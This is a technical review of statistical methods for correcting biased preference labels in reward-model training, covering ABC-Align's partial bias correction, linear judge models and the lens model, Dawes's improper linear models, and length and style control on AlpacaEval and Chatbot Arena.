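| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The correction closed 29% to 55% of the gap between pooled labels and fully trusted ones. The gains on dialogue are uncertain because those results have margins of ±1.9 points. All the margins are also incomplete, since they don't include variation between training runs. Most of the improvement came from the residuals. For summaries judged by Claude Haiku, adding source weights raised the method's score from 74.0% to 74.6%.

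It also needed fewer trusted labels than pooling. With trusted labels on 10% of the 14,764 summary prompts, it reached 73.4%, slightly more than pooling achieved with 30%.

No humans took part in these tests. A reward model supplied the "human" labels for movie reviews, and Claude Haiku supplied them for the other tasks. Xia and colleagues also don't report a model trained on the trusted labels alone, so their results don't show whether the developer should simply drop the cheap ones.

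### When a partial correction does better

*ABC-Align*, posted in September 2026, does include that comparison. It also argues that removing all the bias can be a mistake.

An unbiased correction keeps some error however many cheap labels the developer adds. With unlimited cheap labels, their average would be exact, but the developer would still be estimating their error from only n trusted pairs. With the best λ, the remaining variance is S/n, where S is the part of the trusted labels' variance that the cheap labels can't predict. In the win-rate example, S is (1 − r²) × 0.249, or about 0.158, so with 400 trusted pairs the standard error can't fall below 2.0 points.

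Suppose the developer applies only a fraction a of the correction and leaves the rest of the bias B in place. With unlimited cheap labels, the expected squared error is

(1 − a)²·B² + a²·S/n.

The first term is the bias that remains, and the second is the noise that the correction brings in. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the best weight:

a = B²/(B² + S/n).

The weight is near 1 when the bias is large compared with the noise in measuring it, and near 0 when the bias is small. The table applies the formula to the win rate, with S held at 0.158.

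| Trusted pairs | True bias | Best weight | Typical error, no correction | Full correction | Best partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 points | 0.09 | 2.0 points | 6.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 40 | 10 points | 0.72 | 10.0 points | 6.3 points | 5.3 points |
| 400 | 2 points | 0.50 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 400 | 10 points | 0.96 | 10.0 points | 2.0 points | 1.9 points |

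With 40 trusted pairs and a small bias, a full correction triples the error. But the developer has to know the bias, B, to choose the weight, and an estimate from 40 pairs has a standard error of about 7 points, too large to distinguish a bias of 2 points from one of 10. Mani and colleagues note that earlier methods of combining biased and unbiased estimates performed poorly when the bias was comparable to 1/√n, where the choice of weight matters most.

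*ABC-Align* applies this reasoning to the gradient, the direction in which each training step changes the model. Here, n is the number of trusted pairs in that step's batch. The method adjusts the weights during training, and over many steps its average error approaches that of the best fixed weights in hindsight.

Squared error treats a bias and a random error of the same size as equally bad. But over thousands of training steps with fresh trusted pairs, the random errors largely cancel, while the remaining bias pushes the model in the same direction each time. A developer who is particularly worried about sycophancy may therefore prefer a noisier correction that leaves less bias. An appendix to *ABC-Align* describes a variant that gradually removes the remaining bias.

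The experiments compare four ways of using the same data: trusted labels alone, simple pooling, an earlier unbiased method called PP-SSL that tunes λ during training, and ABC-Align. In the main tests, the researchers trained the scoring layer of a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, on a public set of 80,000 preference pairs. They kept the human labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs and simulated cheap labels for the rest by flipping some of the human labels at random. With 1% trusted labels and 20% of the cheap ones flipped, ABC-Align ranked 77% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for trusted labels alone.

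The flips were random, though, so simple pooling should have worked well with tens of thousands of these labels. It is a little surprising that it trailed by 3 to 7 points. A second test, with 5% trusted labels, is closer to the problem of systematic error because its cheap labels came from real reward models with their own length and formatting biases.

| Cheap labeler | Its agreement with humans | Trusted labels alone | Pooling | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
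|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align comes first in every row, but two of the rows are hard to explain. In one, the untrained labeler agrees with humans no more often than chance. In theory, the best approach is to ignore its labels, which should give 66%, but ABC-Align scored 71%. Some of its advantage must therefore come from something other than bias correction, perhaps more stable training, or chance, since the results have no error bars. In the first row, the cheap labeler agreed with humans on 82% of held-out pairs, so a developer would have done better to use it as the reward model than to train a new one on its labels.

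ABC-Align also performed best when the researchers trained whole policies, using direct preference optimization on about 60,000 pairs with 10% random label flips. With 5% trusted labels, it ordered 72% of held-out pairs correctly. Training on trusted labels alone gave 64% with the same 5%, and 68% with 30%.

In the last experiment, a model learned grade-school math from a reward for correct answers on 5% to 30% of the prompts and from a noisy reward model's scores on the rest. When 5% of the prompts had verified answers, the model solved 72.1% of new problems with ABC-Align, about 1.5 to 2 points more than with PP-SSL, and training on the verified answers alone did worse than both. This is the most direct evidence against dropping the cheap labels, although math answers are easy to check and were scarce here only because the experiment limited them on purpose.

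### Putting raters in the place of the AI judge

Apart from the math experiment, these alignment studies treat human labels as the truth and correct AI labels toward them, or toward stand-ins for them. To correct the human labels themselves, the developer needs a more trusted set of labels to correct them toward.

| Role | Correcting an AI judge | Correcting human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap label | AI judge's choice | Ordinary rater's choice |
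| Trusted label | Human's choice | Test result, later outcome or carefully checked label |
| Target of the correction | What humans prefer | Which response was really better |

The mathematics is the same when the cheap labels come from human raters instead of an AI judge, but the data is harder to collect. The method needs both a cheap and a trusted label for every pair in the trusted sample. An AI judge can label old pairs at any time for almost nothing, but a rater who sees a pair a month later may have new instructions or may have heard the answer. It is safer to draw the trusted sample at random from pairs that raters have already labeled, and then collect trusted labels for those pairs. Occasion noise in the raters' choices doesn't bias the correction, but it lowers the correlation between cheap and trusted labels, so each cheap label improves the estimate less.

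The harder problem is a trusted label that is itself wrong. If cheap labels are off by B on average and trusted labels by T, the measured error is B − T. Subtracting it leaves

truth + B − (B − T) = truth + T.

Suppose the new model is better in 45% of pairs, but the checkers like its friendly tone and favor it in 53%. Raters like the tone even more and favor it in 63%. The correction lowers the estimate from 63% to 53%, which removes 10 of the raters' 18 points of bias. Checking more pairs won't remove the other 8. If the checkers share the raters' bias completely, the measured error is zero, and so is the weight B²/(B² + S/n) calculated from it. ABC-Align would then rely entirely on the raters.

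Correcting toward human labels can add a bias that the cheap labels didn't have. Pham and colleagues found that an AI judge of images favored a consistent style, while people put more weight on photographic realism, even when the image missed some style details in the prompt. Training toward the human labels will favor realism whether or not the user asked for it. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) replaces the trusted sample with several imperfect measurements, so it belongs with the other substitutes for missing outcomes.

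### What makes a label worth trusting

Checkers who work exactly as the raters did are likely to repeat the raters' mistakes. While building Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of open reward models, Liu and colleagues tested how much working conditions matter. The same annotators curated three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set.

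| What annotators had | Average benchmark score of the reward model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new annotation (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking protocol | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The gains are points on an average of reward-model benchmarks. Liu and colleagues did not measure label accuracy in this test, so the 3.2-point gain does not mean that the labels became 3.2% more accurate. Reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, which could explain the 0.4-point gain from ordinary annotation but not the 3.2-point gain.

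Under the full protocol, annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final judgment themselves. An annotator who shared the misconception about the Great Wall would look it up and find the mistake. These tools give checkers information that raters lack, so the two groups are less likely to share factual errors, but the tools do much less to counter a shared liking for a friendly tone.

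Liu and colleagues instead used their human-verified pairs to train a "gold" reward model, then used it with AI judges and another reward model to filter millions of existing pairs. Adding about 14 million of the discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed raised the best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels were probably the wrong way round, though the researchers did not check the reversed pairs. Filtering has no counterpart to the residual term, so any mistake that the gold model and the other judges share ends up in the data.

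The guidelines are another possible source of shared error. A language model drafted them for each pair, and annotators edited and verified them before applying them. If the drafts tend to list length or warmth as qualities of a good answer and the annotators don't correct this, the trusted labels will have the same bias.

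## Replacing a judge with a linear model of the judge

Theil's correction and prediction-powered inference both require some cases with outcomes or trusted labels. A judge model doesn't. Building one takes four steps:

1. Choose cues and measure them for a set of cases.
2. Collect the judge's judgments of the same cases.
3. Fit the formula judgment = w0 + w1 × cue 1 + w2 × cue 2 + … by least squares.
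4. Apply the formula to new cases instead of asking the judge.

The idea is about a century old. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes a 1917 study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. The researcher, Hughes, then fitted a model to a typical expert's ratings. The model closely matched the experts' predictions but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. Its weights showed that the experts paid too much attention to the length of the ear.

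Psychologists who built such models in the 1960s and 1970s found that the model was often more accurate than the judge it came from. This is puzzling because the regression uses no outcomes, so its weights come entirely from the judge's ratings, and a weighted sum of a few cues is presumably cruder than the judge's own method.

### The lens model equation

The explanation comes from the *lens model* of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A judge usually can't observe the outcome directly and has to infer it from cues, as if looking through a lens. We can therefore run two regressions on the same cues, one predicting the outcomes and the other predicting the judgments. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects them:

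accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²).

Accuracy here is the correlation between judgments and outcomes, which earlier sections called r. The other terms are also correlations:

- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear prediction of them from the cues. It measures how predictable the outcomes are.
- Rs is the correlation between the judgments and the best linear prediction of them from the cues. It measures how consistently the judge applies a linear rule.
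- G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is 1 if the judge weights the cues in the right proportions.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge knows something useful that a linear formula based on these cues misses.

To derive the equation, we split outcomes and judgments each into a part that the cues predict and a remainder. Least squares makes both remainders uncorrelated with the cues, so the covariance of judgments and outcomes is the covariance of the two predicted parts plus the covariance of the two remainders. The predicted parts have standard deviations Re·sA and Rs·sJ and correlation G, so their covariance is G·Re·Rs·sA·sJ. The remainders have standard deviations √(1 − Re²)·sA and √(1 − Rs²)·sJ and correlation C. Dividing the total covariance by sA·sJ gives the equation.

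The judge model keeps the predicted part of the judgments and discards the remainder. Its accuracy is G·Re, the value the equation gives for a perfectly consistent judge (Rs = 1).

Suppose G is 0.9, Re is 0.7 and Rs is 0.8. The linear model of the judge has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If C is 0.1, the judge's accuracy is 0.504 + 0.1 × 0.714 × 0.6, or about 0.55, which is lower than the model's. If C is 0.4, the judge's accuracy is about 0.68, which is higher than the model's. The two are equally accurate when C is about 0.29.

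Discarding the remainder therefore removes the judge's lapses of attention and changes of mood, but also any useful knowledge that the cues don't capture. The model is more accurate than the judge if the lapses and mood changes reduce accuracy more than the knowledge improves it. C is small in most studies. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average of 0.05, and Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, cite an average of 0.08.

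### Why the judge's bias survives

The accuracy of the linear model of the judge is G·Re, so it still depends on G. If the judge gives too much weight to one cue, the model does too. Replacing the judge with the model removes random error but keeps the systematic error in the weights.

If G is 0.5 in the example above and C is 0.1, the judge's accuracy is 0.32 and the model's is 0.35, so perfect consistency adds only 0.03. Fitting the model's weights to outcomes instead of to the judge's judgments would raise accuracy to 0.70, because G would then equal 1.

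In the length example from the section on preference data, a rater scored responses as J = q + 0.5·l, where q is quality and l is length. We add random error with a variance of 0.5 to each score and assume for simplicity that the cues include an exact measure of quality. With enough judgments, the regression recovers the formula q + 0.5·l without the random error. Replacing the rater's scores with the formula's raises the correlation with true quality from 0.76 to 0.89, and the share of randomly chosen pairs in the right order from 77% to 85%.

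But response B in that example was slightly worse than response A and one standard deviation longer. The noisy rater chooses B 62% of the time, while the judge model chooses it every time. The model makes fewer mistakes overall, but all its remaining mistakes are due to length. Anyone who relies on the rater to recognize a short, excellent answer would be better off with the noisy rater. Armstrong makes the same point about journal reviewers, who tend to be biased against surprising findings. A researcher with such a finding has a better chance of acceptance if the reviewers are inconsistent.

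A linear model of a judge keeps the judge's mean bias. When the model is fitted by least squares with an intercept, its predictions have the same average as the judgments it was fitted to, so if the judge guesses 20 points too high on average, the model does too. Most studies of judge models can't detect this bias because they measure accuracy by correlation, which a constant error doesn't affect. The model does reduce slope bias, but only the part that comes from random variation in the judgments.

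### Random weights and equal weights

Dawes's 1979 review, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, brought together the best-known early results. In the largest study, by Goldberg (1970), 29 clinical psychologists used 11 scores from a personality test to predict whether other clinicians would diagnose each of 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic. The judge models were more accurate than 26 of the 29 psychologists. When Goldberg fitted the models to 123 patients and tested them on the remaining 738, they still beat 79% of the psychologists, according to Armstrong.

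In 1971 Dawes studied the committee that admitted graduate students to the University of Oregon's psychology department. The committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, and a linear model of the committee's ratings correlated at 0.25. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covered only 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted.

Dawes first explained these results as the lens model suggests, saying that judges follow sound principles but apply them unevenly, and that the regression extracts the principles. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he quoted this explanation and added, "I was wrong." He had asked an assistant to test models with random weights. They built 10,000 models for each task, giving each cue's weight a random size and the sign that common sense suggested, such as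 positive for test scores when predicting grades. They also tried putting all the cues on a common scale and weighting them equally.

The table gives each method's average correlation with the outcome. The last column is for weights fitted to outcomes and tested on new cases.

| Task | Judge | Judge model | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
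| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The models of the judges beat the judges in every task, but models with random weights did about as well as those with the judges' weights, and models with equal weights did better than both. The judges' skill was therefore in knowing which cues matter and in which direction, and their weights added nothing useful beyond that.

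In terms of the equation, random and equal weights work because a formula is perfectly consistent, whatever its weights are. We can estimate G for each set of weights by dividing its formula's correlation with the outcome by that of the best possible linear formula, which Dawes reports for each task. G ranges from 0.46 to 0.92 for the judges' weights and from 0.74 to 1.00 for equal weights. So the judges made systematic errors in weighting the cues, and the models of the judges reproduced those errors.

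Weights can be quite wrong without doing much harm if all their signs are right. If X and Y are uncorrelated cues on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, although each gives double weight to a different cue. Equal weights beat weights fitted to outcomes in some tasks because the samples were small. Dawes puts the minimum for fitting weights at 15 to 20 cases per cue, but the grade predictions used 10 cues and only 90 students.

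A developer can't simply replace the raters with an equally weighted list of good qualities, because equal weights require a known sign for every cue, and the sign is in doubt for a cue such as length. Even if length had no value in itself, the formula would give it as much influence as factual accuracy. The method also works best when more of a cue is better regardless of the other cues. Higher test scores nearly always count in an applicant's favor, but a longer answer helps with some requests and is annoying with others.

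How a cue is scaled can also determine whether the model beats the judge. Libby (1976) asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, based on five financial ratios. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and their models about 72%, the only published case Dawes knew of in which the models failed to beat the judges. Goldberg then pointed out that several of the ratios had very uneven distributions, with a few extreme values. After he rescaled them, the models beat 72% of the officers. Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone would have classified 80% of the firms correctly.

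Einhorn (1972) gives an extreme example of judges with the wrong weights. Three pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each one, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. According to Dawes, the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression of survival on the features they had recorded did predict it. The pathologists could see the relevant signs but couldn't combine them. The right weights had to be estimated from survival times, since a model of the pathologists' ratings didn't help. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, put the model's correlation 0.01 below that of the pathologists themselves.

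### How large the gain usually is

Karelaia and Hogarth combined results from 78 papers published between 1954 and 2006, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The judges had an average accuracy of 0.55 and the judge models 0.64. The gain was larger when outcomes were more predictable, judges were less consistent or less experienced, and C was smaller. Karelaia and Hogarth computed the models' accuracy from each study's G and Re, and point out that a real test would apply the models to new cases.

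Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task, because judges seldom get such help in real life. That left 35 studies and 52 tasks. The judge model did better than the judge in 42 of the tasks, but its average advantage was only 0.07. The advantage was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts (95% confidence interval for experts: −0.07 to 0.10). For four weather forecasting tasks, it was 0.00.

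Kaufmann and Wittmann also adjusted a subset of the results for measurement error and other flaws in the studies, which raised the average advantage to 0.23. That figure estimates the advantage researchers would find if they could measure judgments and outcomes without error. For someone deciding whether to replace a judge, 0.07 is the more realistic estimate.

A developer collecting preference data would probably gain more from modeling hurried crowdworkers than from modeling careful specialists. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, experts were more consistent than novices in comparable tasks but didn't weight the cues any better. Their greater consistency leaves less random error for a model to remove.

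### Information that the cues leave out

An important objection is that many of the early successes came from tasks that put human judges at a disadvantage. Dawes acknowledged in 1972 that the studies compared judges and formulas only on information that researchers could turn into numbers. A clinician who meets a patient may notice much that isn't in a list of test scores. Removing such information keeps C close to zero and almost guarantees that the model outperforms the judge.

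Karelaia and Hogarth's results support this objection. C averaged 0.03 when researchers gave judges the cue values and 0.13 when judges had to find the cues themselves. It averaged 0.03 for novices and 0.17 for experts. Many laboratory papers didn't report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero in those cases.

A related problem is *autocorrelation*, the tendency of successive values in a series to resemble each other. If sales last month were higher than price and advertising would predict, they will probably be higher than predicted this month too. A manager who remembers last month can allow for this, but a judge model based only on price and advertising can't. Most studies avoided the issue by using cases with no order in time, such as patients or applicants.

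As Armstrong describes it, Ashton, Ashton and Davis (1994) had 13 managers forecast how many advertising pages *Time* magazine would sell in each of 14 years. The researchers shuffled the years and didn't say which year the data came from, so the managers couldn't use trends or recent events. Models of the managers' judgments reduced the average error by 6.4%. The managers might have done better than their models if they had seen the years in order.

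Some evidence supports the other side. Bowman (1963) modeled managers' monthly decisions about production and staffing, and Armstrong reports that the models would have improved on the managers' decisions at three of four companies. Armstrong also discusses what Paul Meehl called "broken leg" cues, rare facts that matter a great deal but aren't in the formula, such as a racehorse's broken leg. He says that no study has found these to be a serious problem, but that researchers have hardly studied judge models with time series.

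Preference labels don't usually form a time series, so autocorrelation matters little. Missing information matters much more than it did in the early studies, because text often contains "broken legs", decisive facts that the model leaves out. For example, a response can have an ideal length, clear headings and a confident tone but recommend a dangerous dose of a drug. A rater may notice the dose, but a formula based only on those three features can't account for it.

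### How far a reward model is already a judge model

A developer fits a reward model to raters' choices and then uses it in place of the raters, without checking it against outcomes. This is the same procedure as judgmental bootstrapping. If the reward model's score is a weighted sum of cues, the Bradley-Terry model becomes an ordinary logistic regression of choices on the differences between the two responses' cues. This regression is a judge model fitted to choices instead of scores.

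Go, Kruszewski and colleagues built reward models of this kind in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (2023). They had a language model score each response on 13 qualities, such as factuality, readability and whether it had enough detail. They added the response's length as a 14th feature and fitted the features' weights to people's choices. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the largest weights in one dataset were 0.246 for general helpfulness, 0.235 for enough detail and 0.187 for factuality. These weights show that raters gave detail more influence than factuality, which an ordinary reward model doesn't show, but we can't tell from the preference labels alone whether detail should have had more influence.

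To test stability, Go and colleagues trained two 14-feature models and two standard reward models, with each pair split across separate halves of the data. Within each pair, they selected the best of up to 256 responses with one model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores stayed close for the 14-feature pair but diverged for the standard pair. About 500 labels were enough to make the 14-feature models stable. We should expect this from a formula with so few weights, because random errors in the labels affect it much less. The test can't detect errors that the raters in both halves shared.

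In another test, each model picked the best of 16 responses, and Claude 2, another language model, compared that pick with a random response. On the first dataset, the 14-feature model's pick won 74% of the time, against 59% for a standard reward model of the same size. On the second dataset, the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference well within the margin of error. Because a language model judged these comparisons, they don't show that people would prefer the same responses.

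Features in this method, such as "helpfulness", are overall judgments rather than simple measurements like a patient's test scores. A language model that overrates long or friendly answers will pass this bias on through its helpfulness scores.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used features that a program could compute directly from the text. They analyzed 29,347 responses from PRISM, whose 1,396 participants had rated several models' answers to the same prompt. Length was the strongest feature. A response one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points on a 100-point scale, with other features and the model that wrote it held constant. Relevance to the prompt added 3.69 points per standard deviation, and lists and headings added 1.93. Refusal phrases subtracted 2.14 points.

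Before rating anything, the participants answered a survey about which qualities mattered to them. On average, people who said a quality was important didn't give detectably more weight to the text feature meant to measure it. A developer who wants to know what raters reward therefore has to estimate it from their ratings, as Hughes did with the corn experts. Specific complaints were more informative than broad priorities. The survey didn't ask about length, but participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight.

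Chen and colleagues then predicted which of two responses a participant would rate higher. A linear model fitted to other participants' ratings was right for 65.8% of pairs. A more flexible model with the same kind of inputs gained 1.11 percentage points, and no type of information about the individual participant added more than 0.13 points. Raj's reward model, a neural network that reads the whole text, did only slightly better, ordering 68.3% of PRISM pairs correctly, though it was tested on a different selection of pairs.

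Much of the linear model's success came from information about which AI model had written each response. When participants compared two responses from the same AI model, the feature weights predicted their choice only 54.8% of the time. The rest of the variation must come from random error or from things the 12 features don't measure, such as whether a claim is true.

Chen and colleagues also can't show that the weight on length is a mistake. The median response in PRISM had only 57 words, so many of the longer ones may have been more useful.

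### Where the likeness ends

The classic studies fitted a separate model to each judge, but reward models are usually trained on labels pooled from many people, which hides real differences between them. On the scale Chen and colleagues used to compare participants, the weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of participants preferred shorter responses, other things being equal. The pooled model would still favor longer responses for everyone. Separate models are hard to fit because a typical participant had only six conversations, far too few to estimate personal weights reliably.

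A neural reward model takes the whole response as input and isn't limited to a list of cues or a linear fit. It can learn to penalize a dangerous dose if raters do. In terms of the lens model, its predictions use information that a linear model would discard, so the objection about missing context is much weaker.

The same flexibility preserves more of the raters' bias. Suppose raters like flattery, and flattery is unrelated to every cue in a linear judge model. Flattery will then not affect the model's scores, because the regression treats the raters' reaction to it as part of the unexplained remainder. A neural reward model can detect flattery in the text and learn to reward it. With unlimited labels and a perfect fit, it would remove only the random error in the raters' judgments. With fewer labels, it would also learn some of that error, as Go and colleagues' standard reward models did.

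Removing random error may also explain why Raj got better reward models by relabeling pairs with a model's verdicts. Raj measured success by people's choices, so the experiment couldn't show whether the systematic error had changed.

In the early studies, judge models scored existing patients or applicants. Developers, however, use a reward model to train the policy that writes the responses, so the reward model increasingly scores responses that its own errors favor. A study of a different kind of judgment, where the truth was known, shows how this can happen.

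### Flawed cues for spotting AI text

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked people whether a person or an AI had written short self-descriptions for dating, freelancing and home-rental websites. In the three main experiments, participants were right only 50% to 52% of the time. They agreed with one another slightly more than they would have by chance, so they must have shared some mistaken ideas.

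To find these ideas, the researchers fitted one regression to participants' judgments and another to the true authorship, as in the lens model. The table shows some of the odds ratios. A value above 1 means that texts with the cue were more likely to be judged AI-written or, in the second regression, to be AI-written.

| Cue | Participants' judgments | True authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
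| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |

Participants correctly treated nonsense and repetition as signs of AI writing, though they gave repetition too little weight. They also treated the other three cues as signs of AI writing, but those were more common in human writing. They took first-person words and talk about family as signs of a human author, but neither was significantly related to whether a human wrote the text.

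These errors are worse than the ones in Dawes's examples, where the judges mostly gave cues the right sign. Making such judgments more consistent wouldn't help, because G is close to zero when right and wrong cues cancel out. Using the cues better would have helped. Another group of people marked which texts seemed nonsensical or repetitive, without guessing the author. A simple rule, calling a text AI-written if at least a third of them had marked it, was right 58.8% of the time. Like Einhorn's pathologists, people could recognize useful cues but didn't combine them well.

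One group learned after every judgment whether it had been right, but did no better than the others. Karelaia and Hogarth also found no evidence that learning the outcomes improved people's judgments. People did improve when researchers told them how the cues were related to the outcomes. A developer who has measured the right weights might therefore improve raters' judgments more by teaching them these weights than by showing them their mistakes.

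The regression predicted participants' judgments of new texts with 57.6% accuracy, and a small language model trained on the same judgments reached 58.1%. Both accuracies are low, but the models were still good enough to exploit. Jakesch and colleagues generated many new self-descriptions and used these models to score how human each one would seem. They then showed new participants a sample from the top-scoring fifth.

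People judged 65.7% of the AI texts selected by the judge model's score to be human-written, compared with 51.6% of ordinary AI texts and 51.7% of texts that people had written. Selecting texts by the score therefore made people wrong more often. The researchers only picked from what the AI had already written, which is much weaker pressure than the reinforcement learning that developers apply with a reward model.

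## Removing the influence of a single cue, such as length

A regression of raters' choices on cues shows what raters reward, and a developer can correct for one cue by editing its weight. Suppose the regression is a Bradley-Terry model with two terms, one for the difference in estimated quality between two responses and one for the difference in length. The developer sets the weight on length to zero and recalculates the probabilities. The new probabilities estimate how likely raters would have been to choose each response if both had been equally long.

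Setting the weight on length to zero requires no outcome data, but it assumes that the raters' liking for length was entirely a mistake. The earlier regression of quality on score and length used outcomes to estimate how much of that liking was mistaken.

### Length control on two leaderboards

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an AI model answers 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The score is a win rate, the judge's average probability of preferring the model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that a small change to the prompt could shift this score substantially. GPT-4 Turbo was also the baseline, so it normally scored 50%. It scored 64.3% when told to answer in as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise.

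Their correction fits the judge's verdicts with

log-odds of winning = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + instruction term.

The model term measures how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length term uses a tanh function, which levels off, so each extra word counts for less as the gap in length grows. The length-controlled win rate leaves out the length term.

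Suppose the model term is −0.2, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61. The log-odds are 0.41, which gives a win rate of 60%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.2 and the win rate is 45%.

After this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across different prompts. An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, increased from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although this difference could still be chance (p = 0.07). This correlation compares the AI judge's preferences with those of Arena's voters, who may also favor longer answers. If they do, the closer match suggests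 only that the judge had given length more weight than the voters do, not that length should have no weight.

The regression also has to estimate a model's win rate at equal length, even if none of the model's answers are close to the baseline's length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether each model has produced some long and some short answers. Dubois and colleagues showed how to exploit this. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only strong answers about as long as the baseline's. The judge preferred the resulting set of answers 3.7% of the time, but the regression attributed the losses to short length and estimated a win rate of 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that even without such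 tricks, one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) applied the same idea to people's votes. Arena's ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry model that gives each AI model a score. The paper added weights to this model for differences in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. It divided the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02 and 40 against 20 as 0.33. Length mattered far more than formatting. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

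Style control is still in use. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended it in 2025 to emojis and to how positive an answer sounds. Arena also continues to maintain the style-controlled data. When a user complained that a Gemini model was missing (andreferretti, in *Text style control is out of sync*), a staff member replied that they had just updated it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate was still a common test for new training methods in 2025.

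### When is it right to ignore a cue?

Setting a cue's weight to zero is certain to improve the judgments only if the developer has measured the cue, can separate its effect from that of quality, and is right that raters should not value it.

Length is easy to measure, but a token count may only roughly capture what raters are reacting to. A detailed response and a padded one can have the same number of tokens. Flattery is harder to measure. LMArena's sentiment control sorts answers into five levels from very negative to very positive, so a cheerful correct answer could get the same level as a flattering false one.

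Length can be hard to separate from quality because longer answers often contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides a model's win rate into a part that doesn't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and a part that does, which is the amount of information. In its experiments, length affected the AI judge's verdicts through the amount of information. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang warn that their analysis can't account for cases where the same feature makes an answer both longer and better, such as explaining its reasoning step by step.

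A small calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose length does contribute to quality:

q = 0.6·l + u,

where l is length in standard deviations and u is everything about quality that is unrelated to length, with a standard deviation of 0.8. A rater perceives quality perfectly but likes length a little too much, and gives the score J = q + 0.3·l = 0.9·l + u. A regression on length finds the weight of 0.9, but nothing in the scores reveals that 0.6 of it is deserved and 0.3 is not. Setting the weight to zero leaves only u.

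Two answers explain how to take a medicine. B is one standard deviation longer because it adds a warning about alcohol.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Length (l) | 0 | 1 |
| Quality unrelated to length (u) | 0.3 | 0 |
| True quality | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Rater's score | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Score with the length weight set to zero | 0.3 | 0 |

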